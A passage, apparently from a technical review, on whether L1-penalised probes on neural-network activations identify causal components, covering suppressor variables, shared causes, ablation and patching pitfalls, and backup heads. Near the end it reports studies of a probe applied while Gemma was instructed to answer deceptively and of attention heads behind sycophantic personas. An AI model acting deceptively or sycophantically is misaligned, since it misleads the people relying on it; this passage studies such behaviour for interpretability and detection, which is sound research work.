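The canceller, x2, enters the model with a negative coefficient once λ falls below 1/3, or below about 0.29 if the variables are standardised. A stronger penalty excludes x2, but cross-validation often selects a λ small enough to include it, because x2 improves the predictions.

Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same pair of equations to show that equal and opposite weights don't make the two variables equally informative. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example, in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model that predicts the disease from blood pressure does better if it is also given the patient's age.

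The canceller's weight can even be larger in magnitude than x1's. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) derives the weights for any strength of disturbance. If x1 is s + 3d, then in the original units x1 has a weight of 1 and the canceller has a weight of −3. After standardising, the weights are 3.16 and −3. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) concludes more generally that the disturbance largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights.

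Keeping only the positive coefficients, as some studies of language models do, doesn't exclude cancellers. If x1 is s − d, the regression has to add x2 instead of subtracting it, so x2 gets a positive coefficient.

A zero correlation with the behaviour also does not prove that x2 has no effect. A later layer might itself compute x1 − x2 and use the result to produce the behaviour. Setting x2 to zero would then replace s with s + d and change the behaviour on many runs. In another network, the behaviour might depend on s through a path that does not include x2, so setting x2 to zero would not change the behaviour. The recorded activations and labels could be identical in both networks, so the regression would give x2 the same coefficient.

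### Weights and patterns

Haufe and colleagues addressed the canceller problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They distinguish a model's weights from its patterns. The weights are a recipe for recovering the signal from the measurements. The pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. For a probe with one output, a component's entry in the pattern is

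$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \hat{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y})}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the probe's output, the weighted sum of the activations. In the example with weights of 1 and −1, the output is s. Its covariance with x1 is 1 and its covariance with x2 is 0, so the pattern is 1 and 0, and the canceller disappears. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) confirms this for a two-class problem. It also finds that permutation importance, which shuffles one column and measures how much worse the model predicts, can give the canceller credit.

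A penalised fit cancels only part of the disturbance. At λ = 0.1, the covariances with the output are 0.9 for x1 and 0.1 for x2. A selected component with a large coefficient and a pattern entry near zero is therefore probably cancelling a disturbance.

Brain-imaging researchers use this conversion routinely. In *Adaptive neural network classifier for decoding MEG signals*, Zubarev, Zetter and colleagues (2018) trained a network to classify magnetic recordings of brain activity, using an L1 penalty on the output layer that left a few components with non-zero weights. They multiplied each component's sensor weights by the covariance of the recordings to see where on the head its signal appeared. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies the same multiplication to the weights of classifiers trained on connections between brain regions.

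A pattern still describes an association. In the example of the unread copy, the standardised B has the largest entry in the pattern, ahead of all three causes. If the researcher also computes the pattern for unselected columns, A1, A2 and A3 get positive entries. The conversion therefore corrects for cancellers and recovers some omitted components, but it can't distinguish a cause from a copy.

### A shared cause

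The component from the earlier example that is active only on medical text predicts invented citations because the topic affects both its activation and the behaviour. If half of the questions are medical, and the model invents a citation on 60% of those and 20% of the others, the component gets an unpenalised coefficient of ln 6, or 1.79. Setting the component's activation to zero leaves the overall rate of invented citations at 40%.

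*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, mentions that a probe for parts of speech can similarly succeed by detecting how common a word is, because word frequency correlates with part of speech.

The matched contrasts described earlier remove causes in the prompt, but not causes that arise during the run. For example, a model may begin one answer with "Studies have found" and another with "Many people think". The first opening could activate components for academic style and also make a citation more likely. The style components would then predict invented citations even among answers to the same prompt, whether or not those components help produce the citations.

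### A downstream echo

Suppose a behaviour occurs when, and only when, components C and D are both on, and each is on in half of the runs, independently of the other. A later component, E, comes on exactly when C and D are both on, and it adjusts the tone of the text that follows. E predicts the behaviour perfectly, while C on its own is a poor predictor because the behaviour occurs in only half of the runs in which C is on. A sparse regression therefore selects E, although switching off C would stop the behaviour and switching off E would only change the tone.

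Stopping the recording before the first token of the behaviour does not always exclude echoes. The behaviour may be determined many tokens before it appears, so echoes can build up before the recording stops. Ablating an echo can also change the output, so a researcher has to measure the behaviour itself, not just whether the output changed.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a similar result in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the object tokens, but patching those tokens no longer changed the model's answer.

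### Causes that get a coefficient of zero

A component that is equally active on every run gets a coefficient of zero, even if it affects the behaviour, because its activation is the same whether or not the behaviour occurs. Suppose component K always has an activation of 1, and the behaviour occurs when K plus a standard normal input exceeds 1. The behaviour occurs on 50% of runs, and setting K to zero lowers this to 16%. Mean ablation would also miss K's effect, because K's average activation is 1 and replacing it with that average changes nothing.

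A regression can also miss a cause when it includes the component through which that cause acts. Suppose component A, with a variance of 1, feeds a later component M, which adds independent noise of the same variance, and the behaviour depends only on M. A regression on both components gives all the weight to M, whatever the penalty strength. Yet if the behaviour occurs when M exceeds 2, holding A at its average lowers the behaviour's rate from 7.9% to 2.3%.

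Components in early layers act on the output through later layers, so a single fit over all layers tends to favour the late ones, even when an early component started the behaviour. This may be another reason Tatsat and Shater found most of their highest-ranked latents in the last layer they recorded.

A linear probe can also miss components that matter only in combination. Suppose a behaviour occurs when exactly one of two components is on, and each is on independently in half of the runs. The behaviour then occurs 50% of the time whether the first component is on or off, and the same is true of the second, so the probe gives both a weight of zero. Yet switching off the first component would change the outcome in half of the runs, although the overall rate would stay at 50%.

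This reverse error can also occur with the image models that count objects. Patching object tokens in the middle layers changed the models' answers, even though probes could recover little about the count from those tokens. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* adds that patching alone doesn't show whether such tokens carry the count or only pass on an intermediate signal.

### Whether natural prompts can determine an intervention's effect

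In these examples, identical records can come from networks that respond differently to an intervention. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that this is a general problem. Let H be a model's activations at one layer, over every token position after the first, and let F(H) be its output, which in their experiments is the log-probability of the correct answer. An intervention adds an edit, Δ(H), to the activations. Steering adds the same amount on every prompt. Zero-ablation subtracts whatever the latent contributed, so the edit varies from prompt to prompt. The first-order effect is

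$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\right]$$

The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ gives the output's sensitivity to each activation. On each prompt, the formula multiplies the change in each activation by that sensitivity and adds up the products, then averages these sums over prompts. For small edits, the result is close to the real effect.

Natural prompts may not determine α. Suppose a network has two activations, h1 and h2, and h2 is 1 on every natural prompt. Then F = h1 and F = h1 + 5(h2 − 1) fit the data equally well, because the extra term is zero whenever h2 is 1. Raising h2 by 1 changes the output by 0 under the first formula and by 5 under the second, and any number could replace the 5.

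The proof applies this idea to many dimensions. It adds a term to F that is zero on every natural prompt but nonzero along the direction of the edit. Every correlation, rank test, difference in averages and probe coefficient therefore stays the same, while α can take any value, positive or negative. The argument works unless the average edit is an exact combination of differences between natural activation vectors.

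Whether an edit falls under that exception depends on how much the activations vary. Guo and colleagues grouped their prompts by task, answer and length, with at most 11 prompts in each evaluation group. The differences between activations within a group therefore span at most 10 dimensions, and over 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside them. Even 2,000 runs span at most 1,999 dimensions in a layer of 10,240 neurons, so an edit to one neuron will almost never fall exactly within them.

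The proof also assumes that adding a linear term to F gives another response the network could have. If a researcher knew that the output was a linear function of only a few components, most of these alternatives would be impossible, and the data might be enough. Sparse regression assumes that the output has this form but doesn't test whether it does. The result also applies only to records of activations and outputs. Anyone who can run the network can compute its gradients, which give α for the prompts they use.

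### Three differences between a probe and an intervention

Guo and colleagues also turn a probe into a prediction about an intervention. They fit a least-squares regression of the output on a latent's activation and multiply the coefficient by the average edit. They call the result the probe-implied change, ρ. Its difference from the first-order effect splits exactly into three terms:

$$\rho - \alpha = \text{Stein residual} + \text{omitted-variable term} - \text{edit–gradient covariance}$$

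They give a small example of each. The table adds the actual average change in the output.

| Activations on natural prompts | Output | Edit | ρ | α | Actual change | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | add 1 to x | 1 | 3 | 4 | Stein residual, −2 |
| x1 and x2 vary but are always equal | x2 | add 1 to x1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | omitted variable, 1 |
| x is 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | edit–gradient covariance, −0.5 |

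The Stein residual is the error from treating a slope fitted across prompts as the output's local sensitivity. In the first row, the line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. The residual is zero if the output is linear in the activations, or if the activations follow a normal distribution that varies in every direction.

The omitted-variable term arises because other activations are correlated with the one the probe measures. The coefficient includes their influence, but the edit doesn't change them. This term covers the unread copy and edits at token positions that the probe doesn't read.

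The edit–gradient covariance matters when the size of the edit and the output's sensitivity vary together across prompts. Steering uses a fixed edit, so the covariance is zero. For ablation, the covariance can be large, especially if the latent is rarely active.

The last row of the table shows that α can differ from the true effect. Setting x to zero lowers the output by 0.5 on average, which is the change the probe implies, but the gradient estimate is twice as large. A first-order effect is also a prediction, and we can confirm it only by running the intervention.

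### Results for four models

Guo and colleagues tested these ideas on four models, each with a sparse autoencoder at one layer. Their 11 tasks included naming capital cities, finding antonyms and adding numbers. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others.

| Model | Median size of α relative to the probe coefficient, steering | Correct sign for ablation, gradient | Correct sign for ablation, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
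|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The errors are measured in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability within a task. The latents came from FDFI, a feature-importance method that accounts for correlations among latents.

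The probe's sign agreement scored below chance partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero change as a wrong sign. Their probe read only the last token position, so it predicted no change whenever the latent was inactive there. This largely explains why about 30–37% of the latent–task pairs in GPT-2 and the two Gemma models had a real first-order effect but a probe prediction at or near zero.

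Averaging the activations over positions removed most of this insensitivity. But the averaged probes still typically predicted changes 3 to 18 times as large as the first-order effect, and their predictions had the opposite sign in 16–54% of cases.

Noise also explains some of the gap, because each coefficient was estimated from small groups of prompts. But the gap is larger than noise alone would produce. In simulations where noise was the only source of error, the median size of α relative to the coefficient was 7–23%, compared with 3–5% in the table. The sign disagreements under steering are weaker evidence, since noise alone would cause at least as many. Among 141 pairs where both the coefficient and the first-order effect were clearly different from zero, 27 had opposite signs.

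Gradients predicted the effects of small edits most accurately. When Guo and colleagues steered by a quarter of a standard deviation, the first-order effect had the right sign for all 380 latent–task pairs chosen for their large coefficients. But steps of this size typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. With a step as large as the latent's maximum activation, the sign was still right in 93–98% of cases. At five times that size, the first-order effect was off by more than half for 39–74% of the pairs, depending on the model and how they had chosen the latents.

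They also compared ways of choosing up to ten latents for each task by ablating each chosen set on held-out prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, sets chosen by first-order effect changed the answer's log-probability more than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe coefficient. In Gemma-2-9B, the average change was 2.17 standard deviations for sets chosen by first-order effect and 0.03 for sets chosen by probe coefficient.

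These large differences need some qualification, because a rule that maximises the estimated effect of ablation has an obvious advantage in a comparison of ablation effects. The coefficient rule also tended to pick rarely active latents, so removing them changed little, but the rule still did worse after an adjustment for the size of the edit. The sets chosen by first-order effect did better than those chosen by FDFI in 23 of the 28 combinations, but the overall difference could be due to the choice of tasks. Guo and colleagues designed the comparison after seeing their main results.

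### What carries over to L1-penalised logistic regression

The probes in this study are linear least-squares regressions on one latent at a time, not L1-penalised logistic regressions on many components. The proof about natural prompts still applies to L1-penalised regression, because its coefficients also depend only on the recorded activations and labels. The proof requires the label to reflect the model's own output, apart from random error. A yes-or-no label meets this condition if F is the model's probability of showing the behaviour, but labels from a judge that favours long answers might not.

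The exact three-term formula does not carry over to log-odds coefficients shrunk by a penalty. The three sources of error remain, but their sizes may not add up in the same way. The 17–35% sign agreement applies to this kind of probe and is not an estimate of how well L1-penalised selection would do.

The comparison with correlation is the most relevant selection result because a standardised L1 fit first selects the component most correlated with the label. Guo and colleagues did not test the fit's later choices, which depend on the components already selected.

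### A probe for truth

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer deceptively and ranked 16,384 sparse-autoencoder latents in two ways. One ranking measured how closely each latent's direction matched the probe's. The other used gradients to measure how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each latent. Only 22 latents were in the top 200 of both rankings.

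Ablating 16 to 54 of the shared latents changed the model's answer on 13–27% of statements. Ablating the same number of latents that ranked highly only for the probe changed it on about 6%, and ablating random latents changed it on about 1%. The gap was narrower when Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents on half of the statements and tested them on the rest, with answers changing on 12.2% of statements for shared latents and 8.5% for those that ranked highly only for the probe.

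Ranking latents by gradient alone worked no better than ranking them by alignment with the probe. Ablating the top 16 changed 5.4% of answers with the gradient ranking and 6.1% with the probe ranking. Tiwari and colleagues found the most effective set of 16 by using an L1 penalty to select latents whose activity accounted for the probe's output. The selection depended on how strongly each latent was active as well as its direction. Ablating these latents changed 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as the 18.1% changed by removing the probe's whole direction. A probe can therefore help to find causal components, although its weights alone were a poor guide.

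They also tried a logistic probe with different penalties. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but at the strongest penalty only about 4 of its top 30 latents were also in the top 30 of the unpenalised probe. Such different lists can't all be the explanation of the behaviour.

### Shortlists and alarms

A reasonable defence of sparse regression is that it only has to produce candidates for later tests. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) notes that testing many locations with probes takes little compute, while intervening on all of them takes a lot. Ablating each of 348,160 neurons separately on 500 prompts would take about 174 million runs, compared with 35,000 for a shortlist of 70.

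The truth probe experiment supports this use, since even latents that ranked highly only for the probe had several times the effect of random ones. But the same 2026 work on multimodal training found that the shortlist did not help in one pathway of BAGEL, a model that handles images and text. A probe could read the information well there, but removing one direction or several together had no spatially selective effect.

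Using a shortlist also means that the next stage won't test any cause the regression missed. If the shortlist contains B and none of the three causes, ablating everything on it won't reveal any of them. Including the unselected components that correlate most strongly with the selected ones would add A1, A2 and A3, but would still miss a component that is active on every run.

Gradients weaken the argument for using a probe to save compute, because one backward pass per prompt estimates the effects of all components at once. For 500 prompts, that is about 500 passes. Gradients require an output that changes smoothly with the activations, such as the log-probability of a known answer. Such an output is harder to define for a behaviour that appears only somewhere in a long sampled text, so a probe may still be the easier first step in that case. Where both methods are possible, a researcher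 can shortlist components from each ranking.

An alarm only needs to predict the behaviour, so B in the first example would be a perfect alarm even though nothing in the model uses its output.

### When a coefficient would be causal

A coefficient equals the effect of an intervention if several conditions hold together:

- The log-odds of the behaviour are a weighted sum of the recorded activations, over the whole range that the intervention covers.
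- The table includes everything that influences both the component and the behaviour.
- The table includes nothing that the component acts through and nothing that the behaviour affects.
- The component varies enough independently of the other columns for the data to separate their contributions.
- The selection has kept the right components, and a refit has removed the shrinkage.
- The intervention changes the same quantity as the column records, at the same timesteps, and the researcher measures its effect in log-odds.

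Because of the third condition, the coefficients from a single fit over all layers cannot all be read as total effects. Estimating the total effect of a component in layer 5 requires a table that stops at layer 5. If the table also contains layer 6, the coefficient leaves out any effect that passes through the components recorded there.

A researcher can check some of these conditions, such as independent variation and the choice of timesteps. The second condition, that the table includes every shared cause, is the hardest to check because no statistic computed from the table can confirm it. A researcher can meet this condition by setting the activations at random, which is the reason for running the regression on ablations.

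In the first example, deleting B from the table is enough to make the linear regression's coefficients match the causal effects. The regression then gives A1, A2 and A3 a coefficient of 1 each, and raising any of them by 1 raises the total by 1. But the table doesn't show that B is the column to delete, and the fit that includes B predicts equally well with fewer components.

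## Testing selected components by intervention

To test a selected set of components, a researcher alters them while the network runs and measures how the behaviour changes. The researcher first specifies which components to alter, how and at which timesteps to alter them, which outcome to measure, and whether it should rise or fall. For example, the researcher might predict that zeroing 12 selected neurons at every token will lower the rate of invented citations. If the rate rises instead, the neurons affect the behaviour, but not in the way expected from the regression.

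The test needs runs that the researcher did not use to select the components or to tune the intervention. If a researcher ablated each of 144 heads, none of which had any real effect, and picked the five with the largest measured effects, those five would average about 2.2 standard errors above zero on the same runs but zero on new runs.

### Four ways to alter a component

| Intervention | New activation | What it tests |
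|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Whether the behaviour needs the component's output |
| Mean ablation | The average over many runs | Whether the behaviour needs the output to vary between runs |
| Scaling | The original times a constant | Whether more or less activation gives more or less of the behaviour |
| Activation patching | The value from another run | Necessity or sufficiency, depending on which run supplies the value |

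*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a component, with no reason to be its neutral state. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show how much this can matter. They pair each true statement with a false one that differs only in the attribute it asserts, and express any replacement value $v$ as a dose:

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

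$m$ is the midpoint of the component's activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is the partner's activation minus the statement's own. A dose of 1 leaves the statement's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two activations, and −1 replaces the statement's activation with the partner's.

Suppose a component has an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. On the dose scale, 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 replaces it with the other statement's value. Zeroing the component on the true statement is a dose of −2, which overshoots the false statement's value. Zeroing it on the false statement is a dose of +2, which exaggerates the existing signal. The two effects can cancel when averaged over statements. Setting the activation to 4 gives a dose of 0 on both, but mean ablation does this only if the dataset average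 happens to be 4.

Mean ablation misses a component that is equally active on every run, like K in the previous section. Scaling can increase or decrease an activation. If halving an activation lowers the rate of a behaviour, doubling it should raise the rate, and a researcher can predict both before the test. Scaling has little effect on a component that is close to zero on most runs, such as a rarely active latent. The work on hallucination neurons, which a later section examines, relies on scaling.

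### Necessity and sufficiency

A necessity test removes the component's contribution from runs that show the behaviour. A sufficiency test inserts the component's activation from a run that shows the behaviour into runs that do not.

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, ran both tests on attention heads in five language models. Each prompt contained a record with a website's domain name and IP address, and asked for one of the two. A control prompt contained the same record but asked what category it belonged to. With $y^*$ as the first token of the correct answer to the retrieval question, the two scores for a head are

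$$N = \log p(y^* \mid \text{retrieval}) - \log p(y^* \mid \text{retrieval, head patched from control})$$

$$S = \log p(y^* \mid \text{control, head patched from retrieval}) - \log p(y^* \mid \text{control})$$

An $N$ of 0.7 means the patch halves the probability of the right answer. An $S$ of 0.7 means it doubles the probability of an answer the control question did not ask for.

A component can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose components C and D are each either on or off:

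| The behaviour occurs when | Removing C when both are on | Inserting C when both are off |
|---|---|---|
| C and D are both on | Stops the behaviour | Has no effect |
| Either C or D is on | Has no effect | Starts the behaviour |

C is a cause in both rows, so failing one of the tests is weak evidence against a component. Passing the sufficiency test shows only that the component is sufficient given the rest of that run.

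Kadir and colleagues also ranked the individual entries of the best heads' outputs, once by the effect of ablating each entry and once by how well its value predicted the type of prompt. The same entry came first in both rankings in only one of the five models.

### Changing the probe or changing the model

Changing the inputs that a linear probe weights heavily is bound to change the probe's output, regardless of what the network does with those activations. Tatsat and Shater's ablation check is an example. An experiment that does only this does not test the network.

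Blicharz and Grunwald ran an experiment of this kind on BERT. For each of six text generators, they ran BERT once on 3,750 machine-written and 3,750 human-written texts and stored the state at the first position after every layer. They fitted the L1-penalised probe 15 times, using five-fold cross-validation with three different shuffles. The average Jaccard overlap between the selected sets ranged from 0.67 to 0.76 across generators. Any two fits shared roughly 75–80% of their training texts, so a fresh sample of texts would probably give a lower overlap.

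The patching test replaced the selected dimensions in the stored activations of a human-written text with those of a machine-written text from the same domain, such as news, then passed the result to a second probe that uses all 9,216 dimensions. It also patched in the other direction. A separate test replaced the selected dimensions with their averages.

| Test | Selected dimensions | Random sets of the same size |
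|---|---|---|
| Human text reclassified as machine-written | 1.07–8.15% of texts | 0.08–0.79% |
| Machine text reclassified as human-written | 0.65–5.74% of texts | 0.07–0.77% |
| Accuracy lost after mean ablation, five generators | 0.03–0.11 points | 0.00–0.02 points |
| Accuracy lost after mean ablation, Cohere | 1.06 points | 0.06 points |

Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the selected dimensions are causally relevant and that the signal is "easy to inject, hard to erase", because thousands of other dimensions also carry it. But the classifications come from a separate probe, and they never reran BERT after changing an activation. The stored values for layers 4 to 12 therefore stayed the same after a change at layer 3, which would have affected those layers in a running model.

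In one successful patch, replacing 62 dimensions raised the probe's estimate of the probability that a human-written news article was machine-written from 0.7% to 65.4%. This is a rise of 5.6 in log-odds, which is exactly the sum of the change in each dimension multiplied by its coefficient. Random dimensions produce smaller totals because they tend to have smaller coefficients or to differ less between the two kinds of text. The large ratio between the effects of selected and random sets therefore mostly reflects what was already known, that the selected dimensions predict the label.

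The study supports a detection claim, but its mean-ablation result counts against unique localisation, even for the probe. The study does not test the causal claim about BERT. To do that, a researcher would have to give BERT a relevant behaviour, for example by training it to classify the texts itself, and then patch its activations while it runs.

### Controls

Altering any 70 neurons might change the behaviour a little. Comparing the selected set with random sets of the same size tests whether the selected set has a larger effect. But if most of the random components are inactive, the selected set can easily pass this test, because zeroing an inactive component changes nothing.

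Some studies compare the selected components with controls matched by layer or activation size. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), which studies models that judge cognitive impairment from speech, compares each selected set of neurons with 20 random sets that have the same number of neurons in every layer. For the eight sets with the largest effects, it adds 20 more that also match how often and how strongly the neurons are active. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares each latent with five others of similar activation size, measured at the same positions. The chosen latents did more damage than their controls, even in the quarter with the smallest activations, so activation size alone doesn't explain their effect.

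Matching controls by layer can also make the test too strict. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that in the first layer of several small language models, removing any five heads badly damages performance. Removing a selected set from that layer can do little more damage than removing its controls, so the comparison can't show whether the selected heads are especially important.

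One control is to alter unselected components that correlate with the selected ones. This matters most after an L1 fit, because the penalty may have kept a copy and dropped the cause, as with component B in the previous section. If altering a selected component changes the behaviour as much as altering its unselected near-copy, both may cause the behaviour, but the claim that it is located only in the selected component is false.

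**Unrelated tasks.** An intervention that stops a model from inventing citations may do so by making it unable to write fluently. Kadir and colleagues subtracted the average damage on three control tasks from the damage on retrieval, and kept only heads for which the result was positive. An average can hide severe damage to one task. A head whose removal causes damage of 1.0 on retrieval and 0, 0 and 2.7 on the controls scores 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1 and is kept, so it is better to report each control task separately.

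When the outcome is yes or no, general damage to the model can also look like a specific effect. If removing some neurons makes a model answer "impaired" more often regardless of the audio, those neurons will appear to support the answer "healthy". Adding a third answer option or asking a different question can reveal this bias.

### Effect sizes and intervals

In the example from the first section, zeroing a component reduced invented sources from 40 to 22 in 100 questions. Suppose that 22 questions stopped producing an invented source and 4 started to. The drop is 18 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 27. Ignoring that both rates come from the same questions would give a wider interval, 5 to 31. Narrowing the interval to ±3 points would take about 1,000 questions.

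If the researcher samples several answers to each question, the questions are the independent cases, so any resampling should draw each question together with all its answers. The control sets' effects should be resampled in the same way, because the causal claim is about the difference between the selected set's effect and theirs. A small p-value means that random sets rarely match the selected set's effect, but that effect may still be too small to matter.

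### A misplaced hook and five attention heads

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows how easily an ablation can alter the wrong thing. Each attention layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, and each head produces 64 numbers. The layer joins these into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies it by an output matrix, which mixes all 12 heads together. In existing code, Huang found a hook (a function that changes values while the network runs) that was supposed to zero one head but acted after the multiplication, when the heads were already mixed.

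Suppose two heads produce 3 and 1, and the output matrix returns their sum and difference, 4 and 2. Zeroing the first head's output before the multiplication gives 1 and −1, which is the second head's contribution alone. Zeroing the first number after the multiplication gives 0 and 2, and the 2 still depends on both heads.

Huang compared the two hooks on a copying task, in which the model reads four words, reads the first three again and must produce the fourth. The effects measured with the two hooks had a correlation of 0.057 across all 144 heads, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. A short automated test can prevent this error by checking that the hook changes only the intended numbers before the multiplication and that removing the hook restores the original output.

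With the correct hook, Huang chose five heads on 100 examples and tested them on 100 others. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average (95% interval 0.353 to 0.474), which multiplies the word's probability by about 0.66. The average drop was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five heads and 0.051 for 1,000 sets matched by layer, and none of these 2,000 sets reached 0.412. The chosen heads also had a larger effect than both kinds of control in a rerun with 500 examples and in a smaller model, DistilGPT2.

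The evidence that the heads matter specifically for copying was much weaker. Ablating them also lowered the log-probability of correct answers to arithmetic questions, by about two-thirds as much. The difference between the two drops, 0.139, was larger than for most random sets, but not convincingly so (p = 0.078). In the rerun it shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2 it was 0.492 (p = 0.001), so task-specificity held in only one of the two models. Four of the five GPT-2 heads are in the first two layers, where damage is likely to affect many tasks.

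The same experiment shows why the score must be sensitive enough to detect an intervention's effect. GPT-2 answered none of the arithmetic questions correctly, so its accuracy could not fall. On the copying task its accuracy was 99.5%, and a drop in the correct word's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 would not change that figure. Huang used log-probability because it can detect changes in both cases. A control task that the model does well would still be a better test of general damage, because the model would have a working ability that the intervention could impair.

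### States the network never reaches

Components vary together, so altering only one can put the network in a state it never reaches on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that patching single coordinates will eventually do this for most shapes the set of natural states could have. For example, if the natural states are all the points within a distance of 1 from the origin, they include (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). Copying the first coordinate of the first point into the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from the origin and therefore outside the set.

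When a model is in an unnatural state, its later layers may respond in ways that play no part in the ordinary behaviour. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews earlier work in which a patch succeeded by activating a normally dormant pathway, and notes that other researchers dispute how common this is.

A researcher can check how far the altered activation lies from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, does this with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the average in standard deviations and accounts for correlations. By default it flags any distance above 2, which would include about 5% of natural values for a single normally distributed number. But a natural 64-number output from a head typically lies about 8 from the average, so a threshold based on natural activations of the same component works better.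 Repeating the test with several replacement values also helps. An effect that appears with zeroing but not with patching from a similar prompt may come from the unnatural state, or from a constant contribution that both prompts share.

Even a correctly placed hook has side effects. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer processes it. If removing a component shortens the stream from a length of 5 to 4, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains by 25%. To remove a sparse-autoencoder latent, the researcher should subtract only that latent's contribution from the original activation, because replacing the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction would also delete everything the autoencoder failed to capture.

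### Backup components

A component can cause a behaviour even if removing it changes little, because another component may take over. For example, given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives someone a drink, GPT-2 small should prefer "Mary" as the next word. Three attention heads, called name movers, produce much of this preference. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that ablating all three changes the model's preference for the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

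Gong and colleagues use joint ablation to find such backups. They ablate each candidate twice, once with the three name movers in place and once with them removed, and score it by how much its effect grows. A head whose removal changes the output by 0.02 the first time and 0.60 the second is probably a backup. A head with an effect of 0.60 both times matters, but it isn't replacing anything.

Among the other 141 heads, this score separated the eight known backups from the rest with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ordinary single ablation. Some of the highest-ranked heads were not known backups. As a control, Gong and colleagues repeated the procedure with other sets of three heads, at similar depths, whose removal did similar damage. The AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the method depends on removing the name movers specifically. When they removed the name movers but held the highest-ranked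 heads at their original outputs, the model's preference for the right name dropped sharply, which confirms that these heads had been compensating.

A sparse regression can easily miss backup components, since they may be inactive on natural runs or duplicate a selected component. After ablating the selected set, the researcher should therefore also test unselected components, starting with those that correlate most with the selected ones. This only works if the selected set contains real causes, since removing components that correlate with the behaviour but don't cause it leaves nothing for a backup to replace.

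Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this apparent repair happens without anything switching on. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the model's preference for the right answer, and a later neuron, which they call a counterweight, always subtracts a third of whatever the first one adds, leaving a net contribution of 2. Removing the first neuron also removes the subtraction, so the preference falls by 2 instead of 3, as if something had compensated.

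To tell the two accounts apart, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the signal. A backup's contribution would stay flat until the signal became weak enough and then rise, while a counterweight's would follow a straight line. In four models that judged statements true or false, they identified one or two neurons that account for 53–57% of the effect on the verdict, then measured 81 later neurons and directions as they changed the signal. Of these, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths explained 65–91% of the variation at strengths between them. Ahmad and colleagues had chosen the 81 for their links to words about truth, so the proportions may not apply more widely. In the name-mover task, seven of the ten heads they could test were also counterweights.

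Both mechanisms may operate in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studied ten heads in the language model Pythia-410M that retrieve information from the prompt, removing them one at a time. The response of the backup heads grew with each removal, while the opposition from another group of heads fell almost to zero. Under either account, the small drop in the behaviour is the true effect of removing the component, but it underestimates how much the component contributes while the network is intact.

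### Heads behind sycophancy

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, looked for backups among the attention heads of Gemma-2-9B-it. They had Gemma respond to each of 948 situations involving social pressure, generated by GPT-4o-mini, as a neutral person and as three kinds of sycophant: warm, ingratiating and conflict-avoidant.

The first interventions tested whole directions in the layer states. Injecting eight directions into neutral runs at layer 18 reproduced 98% of the average shift towards the ingratiating persona and 86% of the shift towards the warm one. The warm result had a standard deviation of 230 percentage points across situations, so only the ingratiating result is reliable. Removing such directions from sycophantic runs had less than 7% of the effect of removing the whole layer's output. The ingratiating directions are therefore nearly sufficient but not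 necessary.

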